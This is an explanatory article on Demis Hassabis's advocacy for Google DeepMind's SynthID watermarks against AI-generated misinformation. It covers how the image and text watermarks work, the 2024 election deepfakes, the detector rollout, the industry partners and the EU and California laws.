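# Demis Hassabis on watermarking, SynthID and AI-generated misinformation

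## The launch of SynthID in 2023 and Hassabis's case for it

SynthID is a family of watermarks that Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, developed to mark AI-generated images, audio, video and text. Each watermark is a signal within the content that people are not meant to notice but a matching detector can find. The first version, for images only, came out on 29 August 2023. Demis Hassabis, then the laboratory's chief executive, presented it as a partial answer to deepfakes, which are synthetic or altered images, audio or video that show a person saying or doing something they did not. Since that year he has argued that companies that build media generators must also build ways to identify their output.

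Hassabis founded DeepMind in 2010 with Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman, according to Gizmodo's *Google DeepMind Boss Demis Hassabis Steps Down From CEO Role*. Google bought the company in 2014. In April 2023 Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other large AI group, and put Hassabis in charge, according to *Google's big AI push will combine Brain and DeepMind into one team*. He is a Nobel laureate best known for AlphaFold, a program that predicts protein structures. On 5 August 2026 he stopped running the laboratory day to day. In *The next chapter of our AI momentum*, he and Pichai told staff that Hassabis would become chair of Google DeepMind and chief scientist of Alphabet, Google's parent company, and would continue to lead the drug-discovery company Isomorphic Labs.

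In 2023 Hassabis was speaking as head of the organisation that made SynthID. The main technical paper on the image watermark, which appeared in October 2025, also thanks him in its acknowledgments for "starting, sponsoring and advising" the project.

### Three ways to identify synthetic media

Someone who wants to know where a picture came from can read the file's metadata, run a classifier over the picture, or look for a watermark.

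Metadata is information stored in a file alongside the picture, such as who made it and when. The leading standard, C2PA Content Credentials, is named after the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity. It attaches a signed record of the file's provenance, meaning its origin and edits. The signature makes tampering with the record evident, but it doesn't keep the record attached, and a screenshot is enough to lose it. *SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025) points out that software often strips metadata by accident and that anyone can remove it trivially.

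A classifier is a model trained to guess, from the content alone, whether a machine produced it, so it needs no cooperation from the maker of the picture. Its mistakes can be damaging. Google DeepMind (2024) warned that detection tools of this kind may label a text as AI-generated when it is not. Gowal and colleagues, who have a watermark to defend, consider classifiers generally less reliable than watermarks. They add that even a correct result doesn't identify which system made the image, and they expect detection to get harder as generators improve.

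A watermark stays in the pixels when the metadata is gone, and it can identify a particular generator. But it only helps if someone has added the mark and the person checking has the matching detector. In June 2025, Thomson, Doyuran and Burgess (2025) wrote in *Google's SynthID is the latest tool for catching AI-made content* that the main catch was that SynthID still worked primarily on the output of Google's own AI services. A picture without a mark may come from a camera, another company's generator or a photo editor. UKTN (2023) recalled a British example from the month SynthID launched, when a Labour MP shared a picture of the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, at a beer tap that someone had altered to make him look bad. The alteration didn't involve AI, so no AI watermark could have caught it. Attackers can also try to remove or fake a mark, and researchers have had serious doubts about whether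 watermarks can resist either.

### Summer 2023

When Hassabis launched SynthID, the American election campaign had already had its first deepfake scandal. In early June the team of Ron DeSantis, the governor of Florida and a candidate for the Republican presidential nomination, posted a video on Twitter that attacked Donald Trump for not firing Anthony Fauci, a leader of the government's pandemic response. Reuters' *With apparently fake photos, DeSantis raises AI ante* describes an image of Trump hugging Fauci and another of Trump kissing him on the nose. Michigan Public's *DeSantis campaign shares apparent AI-generated fake images of Trump and Fauci* (2023) reported that three such pictures appeared to be AI-generated. Journalists could only call them "apparent" fakes because they had to rely on the judgement of forensic experts. A watermark could have settled the matter, but only if the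 image generator had added one and someone outside the campaign could have checked for it.

Governments were by then asking for labels on AI-generated content. China had made them compulsory in January, and in June the European commissioner Thierry Breton called for watermarks on everything AI-generated. In the United States, the White House announced voluntary commitments on 21 July from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. According to a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023), these included a process for watermarking AI-generated audio or visual content. ANSI (2023), the American standards institute, quoted a White House document that referred to working "towards developing a technical framework" to help users distinguish such content from content made by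 other users. The wording is weak and does not cover text. The non-profit Common Sense Media welcomed the agreement but told DW that many technology companies had a history of not living up to voluntary pledges.

SynthID appeared less than six weeks after the pledge, making Google the first large technology company to launch a watermarking tool since then, according to an *MIT Technology Review* article excerpted in beSpacific's *Google DeepMind has launched a watermarking tool for AI-generated images*.

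### What Hassabis said at the launch

Hassabis made his case mainly in an interview with the technology site The Verge, which ETCentric's *Google Introduces an AI Watermark That Cannot Be Removed* (2023) quotes. He said detection was coming up more often, and that deepfakes were one obvious and urgent reason. With elections due in the United States and the United Kingdom in 2024, he thought it increasingly important to build systems that could identify AI images. He said the watermark was "robust to various transformations", including cropping and resizing, and did not noticeably alter the picture.

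ETCentric's headline went further than Hassabis did. Watermarks vary in robustness, meaning how well they stay detectable after editing or attack, and *Identifying AI-generated images with SynthID*, the company's launch post (Gowal and Kohli, 2023), conceded that the tool "isn't foolproof against extreme image manipulations". Hassabis had been bolder in a podcast interview earlier that summer, when he looked forward to a watermark that would be hard or even impossible to remove and would probably be part of the generative process. SynthID met neither expectation at launch.

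On X he was more careful, writing that SynthID "isn't a silver bullet for misinformation" and calling it a promising technical solution to some pressing safety issues. The Next Web's *Google DeepMind unveils AI watermarking tool as political pressure mounts* (2023) reproduces the post. Google DeepMind's product page, *SynthID*, had nearly the same wording, so the caveat was the company's language as much as his personal judgement. The caveat has held up well. Two years later, Gowal and colleagues wrote that their watermark alone would not solve misinformation or impersonation, because it needed a wider set of tools, including C2PA, that all the major companies and governments would have to adopt.

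Hassabis also defended keeping the method secret. He told The Verge, in a remark quoted in HubSpot's *Spot The Fake*, that "the more you reveal about the way it works", the easier it becomes for hackers to get around it. He had a point, since an attacker who knows how a detector reaches its decision has a better idea of what to disturb. But the secrecy meant that nobody outside Google could check the claim about cropping and resizing, and the only evidence Gowal and Kohli offered for accuracy was the company's internal testing. Google then published the general design, the training objective and a large benchmark in the 2025 paper, but kept the trained models to itself. Evidently the company had come to think it could safely describe the method as long as outsiders did not get hold of the models.

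### How the image watermark works

The system consists of two neural networks. The first, the encoder, slightly changes the pixel values of a finished picture from the generator. The changes depend on what is in the picture, so the watermark varies from image to image. The second network, the decoder, scores how likely any picture is to carry the watermark, without using the original picture or the prompt. If the score passes a set threshold, the system reports a watermark.

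No engineer draws the pattern. The two networks work one out between them during training, which goes roughly like this. The encoder marks a picture. Software then applies a random edit, say a crop or a change of brightness, to marked and unmarked pictures alike, and the decoder has to tell which are which. Each mistake produces a penalty, and the training procedure adjusts both networks to make the penalty smaller. Gowal and colleagues write the goal as

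$$\min_{f,g}\ \mathbb{E}_{x,\tau}\big[\ell(g(\tau(f(x))),+1)+\ell(g(\tau(x)),-1)\big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad d(x,f(x))\le\epsilon$$

Here *x* is a picture, *f* the encoder, *g* the decoder and *τ* the random edit. The first penalty *ℓ* is for missing a watermark, and the second is for a false positive, which means reporting a watermark in content that has none. The condition on the right keeps the marked picture close to the original. In it, *d* measures how different the two look, and *ε* is the largest difference allowed. Without the random edits, the encoder could hide its signal in fine detail that the first JPEG compression would remove.

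The engineers run the trained decoder on pictures that were not in its training data, then choose a threshold that keeps false positives below a target rate.

Google chose to add the mark after generation, rather than during it as Hassabis had expected, because it has many image models and keeps replacing them. A mark built into one model would need its own detector, and so would the next one, whereas a separate encoder works on the output of any model. A separate encoder is also easier to update or switch off, but it always damages the picture a little and adds some computing time.

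Gowal and colleagues relied on people to judge whether a watermark damaged an image too much, because automatic measures of image quality were poor guides. Team members looked at marked and unmarked versions side by side and tried to pick the marked one. The aim was for them to be right about half the time, give or take ten percentage points. Outside raters saw one version at a time and reported any flaws. For the published comparison, the researchers collected 10,000 ratings per system on 1,000 generated images, with half of the ratings for marked versions, and excluded raters who missed obvious flaws in test pictures. Black-and-white photographs, logos and pixel art were hard to watermark invisibly because changes are easier to see in flat areas. The paper mentions the option of leaving some of these images unmarked.

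The mark can also carry a payload, a string of bits that might identify the model or customer that produced the image. This creates a trade-off between invisibility, robustness and the amount of information carried. A visible mark can easily be robust and hold a lot of information, but an invisible one can change the image only slightly, so adding more bits leaves less room to make it withstand more kinds of edits.

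The benchmark gives an idea of how well SynthID eventually performed. It tested SynthID-O, a variant for outside partners, against several published systems on 10,000 photographs and 30 everyday edits. Two useful comparisons are StegaStamp, an academic system from 2020, and Meta's WAM. The percentages are the share of marked pictures that the detector found after edits of random strength, with the threshold set for a 0.1% false positive rate.

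| System | Payload | All edits | Spatial edits | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SynthID-O | 136 bits | 99.98% | 99.98% | 99.98% |
| WAM | 32 bits | 90.62% | 84.34% | 100% |
| StegaStamp | 100 bits | about 72% | about 25% | 100% |

StegaStamp left the most visible flaws of all the systems in the human ratings. Its stronger mark allowed near-perfect detection under noise, compression and colour changes, but it failed on most spatial edits, so strengthening a mark does not fix a system's weakness against a particular kind of edit. SynthID-O did well throughout, and its result on spatial edits supports Hassabis's earlier claim about cropping and resizing. However, this evidence came later, from his own laboratory, and concerns a later variant than the one he was discussing.

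The payload is harder to recover than the mark is to detect. When the testers combined several edits at their harshest settings, the detector still found 98% of the marks but read only about 89% of the individual bits correctly. That is about 14 errors in a 136-bit message, so a practical system has to use part of its capacity for redundancy. A false positive rate of 0.1% still means a thousand false alarms for every million unmarked pictures. An operator can set a stricter threshold, but the detector will then miss more marks.

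### The first release

Gowal and colleagues see watermarking's promise against misinformation in a company's ability to mark all its generated content consistently, with one scheme or very few. The August 2023 release fell far short of that. Google called it an "experimental launch", according to Axios' *Google debuts a new way to watermark AI-generated images* (2023), and offered it to a limited number of customers who were using the image generator Imagen on Vertex AI, its cloud platform for machine learning. Those customers could choose whether to add the mark. Google did not release a public detector that voters or newsrooms could use. Hassabis and the company both spoke of sharing the technology more widely later.

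Customers with the tool saw one of three results. A green tick meant the picture, or part of it, probably came from Imagen, and a yellow triangle signalled caution. A grey cross meant the tool had found no watermark and the picture was unlikely to come from Imagen. The grey cross could be misleading because the watermark was optional. An Imagen picture made without the watermark would have received the same cross as a genuine photograph.

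## The 2024 elections and the move to text and video

At the start of 2024, SynthID watermarked images and music from Google's Imagen and Lyria models, but there was still no public detector for either. Hassabis had cited that year's American and British elections as a reason to build the tool. During 2024, Google extended the watermark to text and video, signed an industry pledge on election deepfakes and stopped its chatbot from answering many questions about elections. Hassabis barely mentioned elections in his best-known appearances that year.

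### What Hassabis said in 2024

In February his interviewers had another problem to ask about, because Google's chatbot Gemini had produced pictures of people of colour in Nazi-era uniforms. Google suspended Gemini's ability to generate images of people. Just before the suspension, Hassabis recorded a long interview for the Hard Fork podcast, *Demis Hassabis on Chatbots to AGI* (2024). Its chapter list includes Gemini, open-source models and "p(doom)", the probability that AI ends in catastrophe, but not elections or deepfakes, though he may have mentioned them in passing. A listener's write-up, *Notes on Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast with Demis Hassabis*, singled out only the Gemini pictures and p(doom).

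A few days later Steven Levy of Wired interviewed him on stage at Mobile World Congress, a telecoms trade fair in Barcelona. Hassabis said Google had meant the image feature to show a wide range of people but had applied it "too bluntly". *Discover new drugs in months, not years, with AI* (Yong, 2024) also quotes him asking "how do you prevent bad actors from accessing and repurposing these technologies for harm". He wanted a joint discussion of the question, which Yong's bracketed summary says would involve governments, big technology companies and civil society. Mobile World Live's *Google AI expert tackles inappropriate images and bad actors* gives a similar account. Neither article mentions elections, deepfakes or watermarks, nor does AI Business' longer report of the talk, *Google DeepMind CEO on AGI, OpenAI and Beyond*.

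James Manyika, a senior vice president at Google, announced the new watermarks at Google I/O, the company's developer conference, on 14 May. He said the company had to consider how people might misuse its more realistic images and videos to spread misinformation. Shah (2024), in *Google's AI Watermarks Will Identify Deepfakes*, also attributes these remarks to Manyika. Some press reports instead credit Hassabis with presenting the watermarks, including an article in The Verge quoted in Slashdot's *Google's Invisible AI Watermark Will Help Identify Generative Text and Video*. The transcript in Chiang's *Think in Context* (2024) contradicts this. Hassabis spoke about AlphaFold, a prototype assistant and the video generator Veo, and never mentioned SynthID, misinformation or elections.

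*Google boss ‘cautiously optimistic’ about protecting elections from deepfakes* (Landi, 2024) appeared two days after the conference. The boss in the headline was Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive.

Hassabis discussed misuse again in August, on Google DeepMind's podcast. According to Stein-Perlman's summary, *Demis Hassabis* (2024), he distinguished "human misuse" from an AI system "going off the rails" and said the two needed different solutions. He also called open-sourcing a model "a one-way door", because a company can cut off a bad actor who uses its proprietary model but can't recall a model it has given away. This also matters for watermarks, since anyone who runs an open model can leave them out.

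In these appearances Hassabis added almost nothing to his 2023 argument about elections. His main contribution to the subject in 2024 was a technical paper he co-wrote on text watermarking.

### What Google did before the votes

On 8 February Google joined the steering committee of C2PA, the coalition behind Content Credentials. Google was now backing signed metadata as well as its own watermark.

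Eight days later, at the Munich Security Conference, Google and 19 other companies signed the AI Elections Accord, a voluntary agreement to combat deceptive AI content in that year's elections. The signatories promised to work on provenance and watermarking, look for deceptive election content on their services and be open about their policies. They did not promise to ban or remove every election deepfake. Unlike the White House commitments of 2023, the accord included TikTok and X. This was useful because a label on a fake does little to help voters unless the platforms where they see the fake check for the label and show it.

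In January, voters in New Hampshire had received calls that used a cloned version of President Joe Biden's voice. At a panel on the sidelines of the Munich conference, Brad Smith of Microsoft called the recording "a deepfake designed to deceive people", according to GZERO Media's *Voters beware elections and the looming threat of deepfakes*.

Google also restricted Gemini's answers to questions about elections. It announced the limits in December 2023 and extended them to other countries with elections in 2024, including India. Gemini referred people who asked about a candidate or party to Google Search. This was blunter than a watermark because it blocked accurate answers along with false ones, but it didn't depend on anyone checking the output later.

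Google DeepMind introduced watermarks for text and video in May. For video, it adapted its image method to mark the pixels of every frame. In *Watermarking AI-generated text and video with SynthID* (2024), the company promised to watermark every video that Veo made in VideoFX, an experimental tool. But few people could use VideoFX yet. Hassabis told the I/O audience that some of its features would reach "select creators" over the coming weeks and that everyone else could join a waiting list. The text watermark was deployed much more widely, in the Gemini app and website.

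### How people were misusing generative AI

In June, Marchal, Xu and colleagues (2024) from Google DeepMind, Google's Jigsaw unit and Google.org published *Generative AI Misuse*, a study of actual misuse. Hassabis was not an author. The researchers gathered media reports from January 2023 to March 2024 using a tool that monitors social media, blogs and news sites, and added a manual keyword search. After removing duplicates and irrelevant items, they were left with 191 cases. Two of the researchers independently read each report to identify the tactics, and the team discussed any disagreements.

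In nearly nine in ten cases, people used the ordinary abilities of AI tools and did not attack the tools themselves. Most cases required little technical skill. The most common goal was to influence public opinion, at 27% of cases. Making money from products and services accounted for 21%, and scams and fraud for 18%. Political cases often used emotive pictures of war, unrest or urban decay, some of them from party staff in the United States, Canada and New Zealand.

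The breakdown by medium shows that an image watermark could have covered few of the cases. The most frequent tactic was impersonating a real person. Marchal and colleagues counted 56 instances, of which 28 used audio, 21 video, four images and three text. Text was more common in fake online personas and in bulk content, such as spam sites. Google therefore had good reason to move beyond still images. However, voice cloning was the larger gap for elections, and the new watermarks for text and video did not address voices cloned with other companies' tools.

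These figures cover cases that journalists noticed, and journalists prefer dramatic ones. Covert operations may be missing, according to the study. The count also does not reflect how many people saw each fake, so the 27% figure does not measure influence on voters.

Marchal and colleagues considered watermarks and detection tools promising but "far from panaceas", because people who want to deceive will adapt. They also recommended restricting some model capabilities where the risk is high, and "prebunking", which means teaching people to recognise a manipulation technique before they meet it.

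Two of their examples show where a watermark would and wouldn't help. Consultants for a sheriff in Philadelphia used AI to invent favourable news stories for her campaign website. The deception relied partly on hiding where the stories came from, so a detectable watermark could have exposed it. In other cases, prominent people have dismissed damaging recordings as AI fakes, a tactic known as the liar's dividend. Watermarking can't disprove such claims, because a recording without a watermark could still be fake.

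### How the text watermark works

Finished text has much less room for hidden changes than a finished picture, so the text version of SynthID adds its watermark while the model is writing. *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See and colleagues, 2024) described the method in *Nature* on 23 October. Hassabis is the second-to-last of its 24 authors.

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability. Software then draws one at random according to those probabilities, and the watermark changes only how that draw is made.

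First, the software combines the last four tokens with a secret key to produce a number called a seed. It uses the seed to give every possible token a score of 0 or 1 for each round of a tournament. The scores look random to anyone without the key, but the same four tokens and key always produce the same scores.

Next, the software draws several candidate tokens from the model's probabilities. A three-round tournament needs eight, and the same token may appear more than once. The candidates meet in pairs, and the one with the higher first-round score advances, with ties broken at random. The second and third rounds each use a new set of scores. The winner becomes the next token.

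A detector with the key can work out all the scores again from the text alone, without running the language model. It then takes their average:

$$\text{Score}(x)=\frac{1}{mT}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{\ell=1}^{m}g_\ell(x_t,r_t)$$

Here *T* is the number of tokens, *m* the number of rounds, and *g* the score of token *x* in round *ℓ*, given the seed *r*. The average should be close to 0.5 in unmarked text and higher in marked text, where high-scoring tokens have won the tournaments.

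How much higher depends on how much choice the model had. Take a single round with two candidates, and let *c* be the probability that both draws produce the same token. When they do, the tournament has nothing to choose between and the expected score is 0.5. When the two tokens differ, the winner scores 1 unless both tokens have a 0, which happens a quarter of the time, so the expected score is 0.75. Together that gives

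$$0.5c+0.75(1-c)=0.5+0.25(1-c)$$

*c* is 0.5 if two words are equally likely and about 0.9 if one word has a probability of about 95%. The last column below compares the expected result with random variation in unmarked text, where the standard error of the average is 0.5 divided by the square root of the number of tokens.

| *c* | Tokens | Expected score | Standard errors above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
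| 0.5 | 200 | 0.625 | 3.5 |
| 0.5 | 50 | 0.625 | 1.8 |
| 0.9 | 200 | 0.525 | 0.7 |

If the operator accepts a false positive rate of 1%, the threshold is about 2.3 standard errors above 0.5. At that threshold, this one-round detector would catch roughly nine in ten of the 200-token texts in the first row, but only about a quarter of the 50-token texts. The signal in the last row is a fifth as strong as in the first, so a text would need to be 25 times as long, or 5,000 tokens, to be caught at the same rate as a 200-token text in the first row.

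The real system does better than this toy version because it uses more rounds. Dathathri and colleagues generally used 30. Each round adds evidence but leaves less choice for the next, so later rounds contribute less. More rounds don't help when the model has only one plausible next word. Google DeepMind's examples of prompts poorly suited to watermarking were a question about the capital of France and a request to recite a Wordsworth poem. A watermark would also be difficult to detect in a one-line lie about when the polls close, because the line contains too few tokens. An essay or a long fake news article gives the detector far more tokens to score.

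With two candidates per match, favouring high-scoring tokens doesn't distort the writing on average. Say the model gives one word a 90% probability and a second word 10%. If only the first word has a score of 1, its chance of winning rises to 99%. If only the second has a 1, the first word's chance falls to 81%. In a tie it stays at 90%. These cases balance out, so over many seeds the first word still appears 90% of the time. With three candidates per match, its share would fall to about 88%. Dathathri and colleagues offer larger matches as an option for operators who want a stronger watermark and can accept some loss of quality.

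Google could open-source the tool in October, even though Hassabis had defended secrecy in 2023, because each operator can use the published method with its own secret key.

### The test on Gemini

Pushmeet Kohli, a vice president at Google DeepMind and a co-author of the paper, set out three requirements in Axios' *Google DeepMind open sources its AI text watermarking tool* (2024). The watermark must not change the meaning or quality of the text, the detector must be accurate, and the system must run at scale without using much computing power.

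To test whether the watermark affected quality, the company ran an experiment on live Gemini users. It sent a random share of queries to a model with the watermark and an equal number to one without it, then compared the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings across about 20 million responses. The thumbs-up rates differed by 0.01% and the thumbs-down rates by 0.02%, both slightly in favour of the watermarked model and neither statistically significant. Only some users rate answers, but Dathathri and colleagues also had raters compare watermarked and unwatermarked answers to 3,000 questions side by side, and found no significant difference.

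Watermarking also slowed text generation only slightly. On Gemma 7B, one of Google's open models, a 30-round tournament raised the time per token from 15.527 to 15.615 milliseconds, or 0.57%.

The experiment with 20 million responses is strong evidence that users don't mind the watermark, but it didn't test whether the watermark catches misinformation. The published detection tests used smaller open models, and in those SynthID found more watermarked text than the best comparable methods at the same text length. The paper acknowledges that providers have to coordinate, that nobody can easily enforce a watermark on open models, and that paraphrasing weakens the watermark.

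### Fears and results

Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, played down the danger before the year's later votes on the grounds that little had happened so far. *Meta's Nick Clegg Downplaying AI Election Fears*, from CASMI, a research centre at Northwestern University, compared this to the early days of the pandemic, when some states had few cases and saw little cause for worry. The objection was fair at the time, but in December, after most of the year's elections, Meta described the impact as modest and reported that AI content on elections, politics and social topics made up less than 1% of the misinformation its fact-checkers had rated during the major votes.

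Meta has an interest in that conclusion, and its figure leaves out anything the fact-checkers didn't see. But the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, independently reached a similar view. It counted 16 viral cases of AI disinformation or deepfakes during the British general election campaign and found no evidence that they changed the result. It was more worried about slower damage, such as confusion over which content was real.

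Watermarking contributed very little to this outcome. The Biden call went out two days before the New Hampshire primary and urged Democrats to save their votes for November. A political consultant commissioned it, and the voice came from software by ElevenLabs, which was not part of Google's watermarking system. Forensic analysis of the audio pointed to that software, and investigators traced the calls. Even a perfect watermark would not have helped the people who picked up the phone, because they had no detector to check the call.

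A watermark would have been equally useless against a video that falsely accused Kamala Harris, the Democratic candidate, of a hit-and-run. Microsoft attributed the video to a Russian influence operation that had used an actor to tell the story. Like the altered picture of Rishi Sunak in 2023, it could be made without generative AI.

No public evidence links any of the best-known fakes to a Google model. Other measures are more likely to have made some difference, including Gemini's refusal to discuss elections and similar limits on other AI tools. Meta said its image generator had rejected 590,000 requests for pictures of the American candidates in the month before election day. But it is impossible to tell from this figure what people would have done with the pictures, or how many used another tool instead.

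A different Harris video, from July, is the most helpful case for Hassabis. Its creator put a cloned version of her voice over campaign footage and labelled it a parody. Elon Musk then shared it on X without the label, and it reached a huge audience. An audio watermark could have stayed with the clip even without the label. But the voice generator would have had to add one, and X, which had signed the accord in February, would have had to look for it and tell its users.

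## From a Google tool to a shared industry mark, 2025 to 2026

After the 2024 elections, Google spent two years working on two gaps in SynthID. The public had no detector, and other companies' tools didn't add the watermark. Google opened its detector to the public in stages and persuaded other companies, including OpenAI, to put the watermark in their own output. By the summer of 2026, Hassabis was also asking for websites and browsers to look for watermarks automatically, and he hoped for something close to a legal duty to make synthetic media detectable.

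### The detector and the partners

The SynthID Detector is a website that checks an uploaded file for the watermark. It can also highlight which part of a picture or recording carries the mark, which helps when someone has pasted a synthetic object into a real photograph. Google announced the site in May 2025 and gave access to selected journalists, media professionals and researchers. By then the company had marked over 10 billion pieces of content, according to Google's *SynthID Detector*.

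Other people could first check images on 20 November 2025, when Google let Gemini app users upload an image and ask whether Google's AI had made it. In *How we're bringing AI image verification to the Gemini app*, Kohli and Richardson (2025) put the total number of watermarked items at 20 billion. They also said that Gemini would look for the watermark and then "use its own reasoning" to write a reply. The reply therefore combines watermark detection with the chatbot's inference, and may rest on inference alone when an image has no watermark.

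The chipmaker Nvidia became the first partner in 2025, agreeing to watermark video from its Cosmos models, which simulate physical environments, mainly for training robots and self-driving cars. That was a useful test of cooperation but did little about misinformation. On 19 May 2026, Pichai (2026) made the more important announcement in *I/O 2026*, naming OpenAI, ElevenLabs and the South Korean internet company Kakao as new adopters. He said that people correctly identify high-quality deepfake videos only about a quarter of the time, and conceded that watermarking "only works at scale" if more companies join.

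OpenAI started by watermarking images from ChatGPT, its coding tool Codex and its developer interface, and added audio on 31 July. It had been attaching Content Credentials to its images since 2024. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) explains that the company kept the credentials alongside the more durable watermark because metadata can hold more information.

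At first users needed two checkers. Simons (2026) noted in *Google's cross-model AI detection tool is finally available for all* that Gemini could find only Google's marks and OpenAI's site only OpenAI's. On 7 October 2026 Google opened the Detector to everyone. It reads marks from Google, OpenAI, Nvidia and Kakao, and Google promised support for Apple "soon". ElevenLabs, whose software produced the fake Biden call of 2024, had signed up in May but was not on the list, so the public detector still had a gap in voice cloning.

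| Date | Google's running total (at least) | Who could check |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | 10 billion items | Selected journalists, media professionals and researchers |
| 20 November 2025 | 20 billion items | Users of the Gemini app, for images |
| 19 May 2026 | 100 billion images and videos, 60,000 years of audio | Users of the Gemini app and Search, with Chrome to follow |
| 7 October 2026 | 180 billion images and videos, 240,000 years of audio | Anyone with a Google, OpenAI or Apple account |

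The 2025 totals count "pieces of content" of every kind, so they aren't exactly comparable with the later ones. Between May and October 2026 the number of marked images and videos grew by about 80 billion, or roughly 570 million a day. Constantin (2026), in *Google opens SynthID Detector to all to spot AI images, video, audio*, reports that the checks in Search, Gemini and Chrome handle just over a million requests a day, or about one for every 570 new marked items. Most of those items deceive nobody and don't need checking. Still, a system that checks a file only when someone suspects it and uploads it will miss nearly everything. The totals also don't show what share of the world's synthetic media carries the mark, since they count only what Google knows about.

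The October site gives more caveats about negative results than the 2023 tool, which told customers that an unmarked picture was unlikely to come from Imagen. Its front page says it is "not a general AI detector". Its FAQ says that a file without a detected mark may still be synthetic, as Rijo (2026) reported in *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies*. For instance, the file may have been made before its maker adopted SynthID. A positive result doesn't show whether a picture is wholly synthetic or a real one retouched with AI.

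The public site accepts images, video and audio, but no longer text. It sets daily limits and bans bulk checking by software, so a social network can't use it to screen uploads. For bulk checking, Google launched a paid detection service for businesses on its cloud platform in May, starting with a small group of partners.

### What Hassabis asked for in 2026

Hassabis was still chief executive of Google DeepMind when he spoke about this in May, June and July. During the week of I/O, he told Harry McCracken in Fast Company Middle East's *Demis Hassabis isn't shying away from AI's biggest questions* (2026) that he was glad to see the industry "coalescing around watermarking that is robust". He said this was necessary for the next step, in which sites would identify synthetic content automatically. He added that browsers might eventually do it too, so that checking would take "almost no effort".

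This went beyond his 2023 case, which had been about building the mark and the tool to read it. It was also partly a request to his own employer, since Google owns the most widely used browser and the largest video site. YouTube already had labels for AI-generated content, but in Chrome the new feature worked only when a user asked Gemini whether a picture was made with AI. Google could make much of this checking automatic without waiting for anyone else.

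He went further at Cannes Lions, an advertising festival, on 23 June. Reed Albergotti of the news site Semafor asked whether the industry's arguments over disclosing AI use would last, and Hassabis addressed misinformation first. According to the transcript in *DeepMind Chief Demis Hassabis Says Google's Still Winning AI Talent* (2026), he said that anyone creating generative media should supply provenance detection with it, and he hoped that "eventually that should become almost a regulation". Marketing Edge's *Cannes Lions 2026* (2026) omits the words about regulation and changes "sort of unhackable" to "unhackable".

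Hassabis was unsure about disclosure. He compared AI to Photoshop and doubted that creators needed to announce that they had used it for part of a work, "other than you should know that the output was synthetically generated". That exception would still require much of the disclosure he doubted was necessary. If every browser flagged SynthID marks, an advertiser who used AI to tidy up the background of a real photograph would get the same flag as someone who generated the whole scene. The label would need to include details of the edits to preserve his distinction between using a tool and producing a synthetic work. Content Credentials can record those details, but the Detector gives only a yes-or-no answer.

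In July Hassabis published an essay proposing an American-led standards body for AI, based on FINRA, a non-profit that regulates American brokers. FINRA is funded by the firms it oversees and answers to the Securities and Exchange Commission. Companies would at first volunteer their models for testing up to 30 days before release, and testing could become mandatory later. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) reported that he had briefed the Trump administration, other laboratory heads and European officials, and wanted the body running by the end of the year.

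Provenance is a small part of this plan. The tests would mainly measure dangerous abilities in areas such as cybersecurity and biology, and look for signs of deception by the models themselves. *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis calls for creation of AI standards body* (Deutscher, 2026) quotes a passage saying that the tests could also ensure best practices "such as digitally watermarking AI-generated images". The passage gives images as its only example and does not mention audio, detectors or platforms. Since the body would examine the most advanced models, it would probably never test a modest voice cloner or an old image generator, which are good enough for most deepfakes. The proposal supports what Hassabis said at Cannes but does not provide a way to carry it out.

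### How much of SynthID is open source

At Cannes Hassabis also said that Google had "open-sourced it and given it to the rest of the industry to use", and immediately named OpenAI and Nvidia as adopters. He conflated open-sourcing the technology with sharing it with other companies. Only the text watermark is open source, and Google has not released the trained encoder and decoder for images.

The distinction matters because the partners he named are using the closed part. OpenAI began with images and Nvidia with video, each through an agreement with Google. Google's May announcement, *Making it easier to understand how content was created and edited*, was more exact than Hassabis, listing "open-sourcing our SynthID text watermarking technology" separately from the partnership with Nvidia. OpenAI similarly describes C2PA as an open standard and SynthID as a watermarking signal it adopted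 through a partnership.

A small company that wants its images to show up in the Detector therefore needs Google's agreement and can't just download the code. Anyone who wants to run the detector independently needs that agreement too. There are security reasons for keeping the detector closed, but "open-sourced" is the wrong word for images, audio and video, and "licensed to partners" would be closer.

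### What the law already requires

Hassabis spoke of regulation as something for the future. Europe and California had both passed laws on the subject in 2024.

Article 50 of the EU AI Act requires providers of generative systems to mark synthetic audio, images, video and text in a machine-readable way that makes them detectable as artificial. The marking methods must be effective, robust and able to work with one another as far as technically feasible. The Act as adopted set a starting date of 2 August 2026, less than six weeks after the Cannes talk, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed giving systems already on the market more time. On 5 October 2026 OpenAI extended its provenance work to text in the EU, citing compliance with the Act.

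The same article goes further than Hassabis on disclosure. It requires anyone who uses AI to make a deepfake to say so, though the duty is lighter for work that is evidently artistic, satirical or fictional. An advertiser couldn't use his comparison with Photoshop to avoid disclosure if the advertisement showed a real person saying something they never said.

California's AI Transparency Act requires providers of generative systems with more than a million monthly users to put a hidden disclosure in images, video and audio, and to offer the public a free detection tool. In 2025 the state's legislature moved the Act's start date from 1 January to 2 August 2026. It also required large platforms, from 1 January 2027, to look for standard provenance data and show users what they find, which is close to what Hassabis wanted from websites. Sites that host AI models for download may not knowingly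 offer models that omit the required disclosures.

Neither law requires companies to use SynthID. A company can comply with a different watermark and detector, as Meta may do. Meta runs its own checker for images from its Muse Image models, but Constantin recalls that Reuters found in July that the tool missed Meta's own AI-generated images after they had been cropped. The laws could raise the share of marked media quite quickly and still leave fact-checkers with several sites to try.

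### Pictures without a mark

The main objection to Hassabis's plan is its incomplete coverage. Content from open models and from companies that don't take part can go unmarked, and platforms may not show a mark that is there. How serious this is depends on how much a person can conclude when a check finds no mark.

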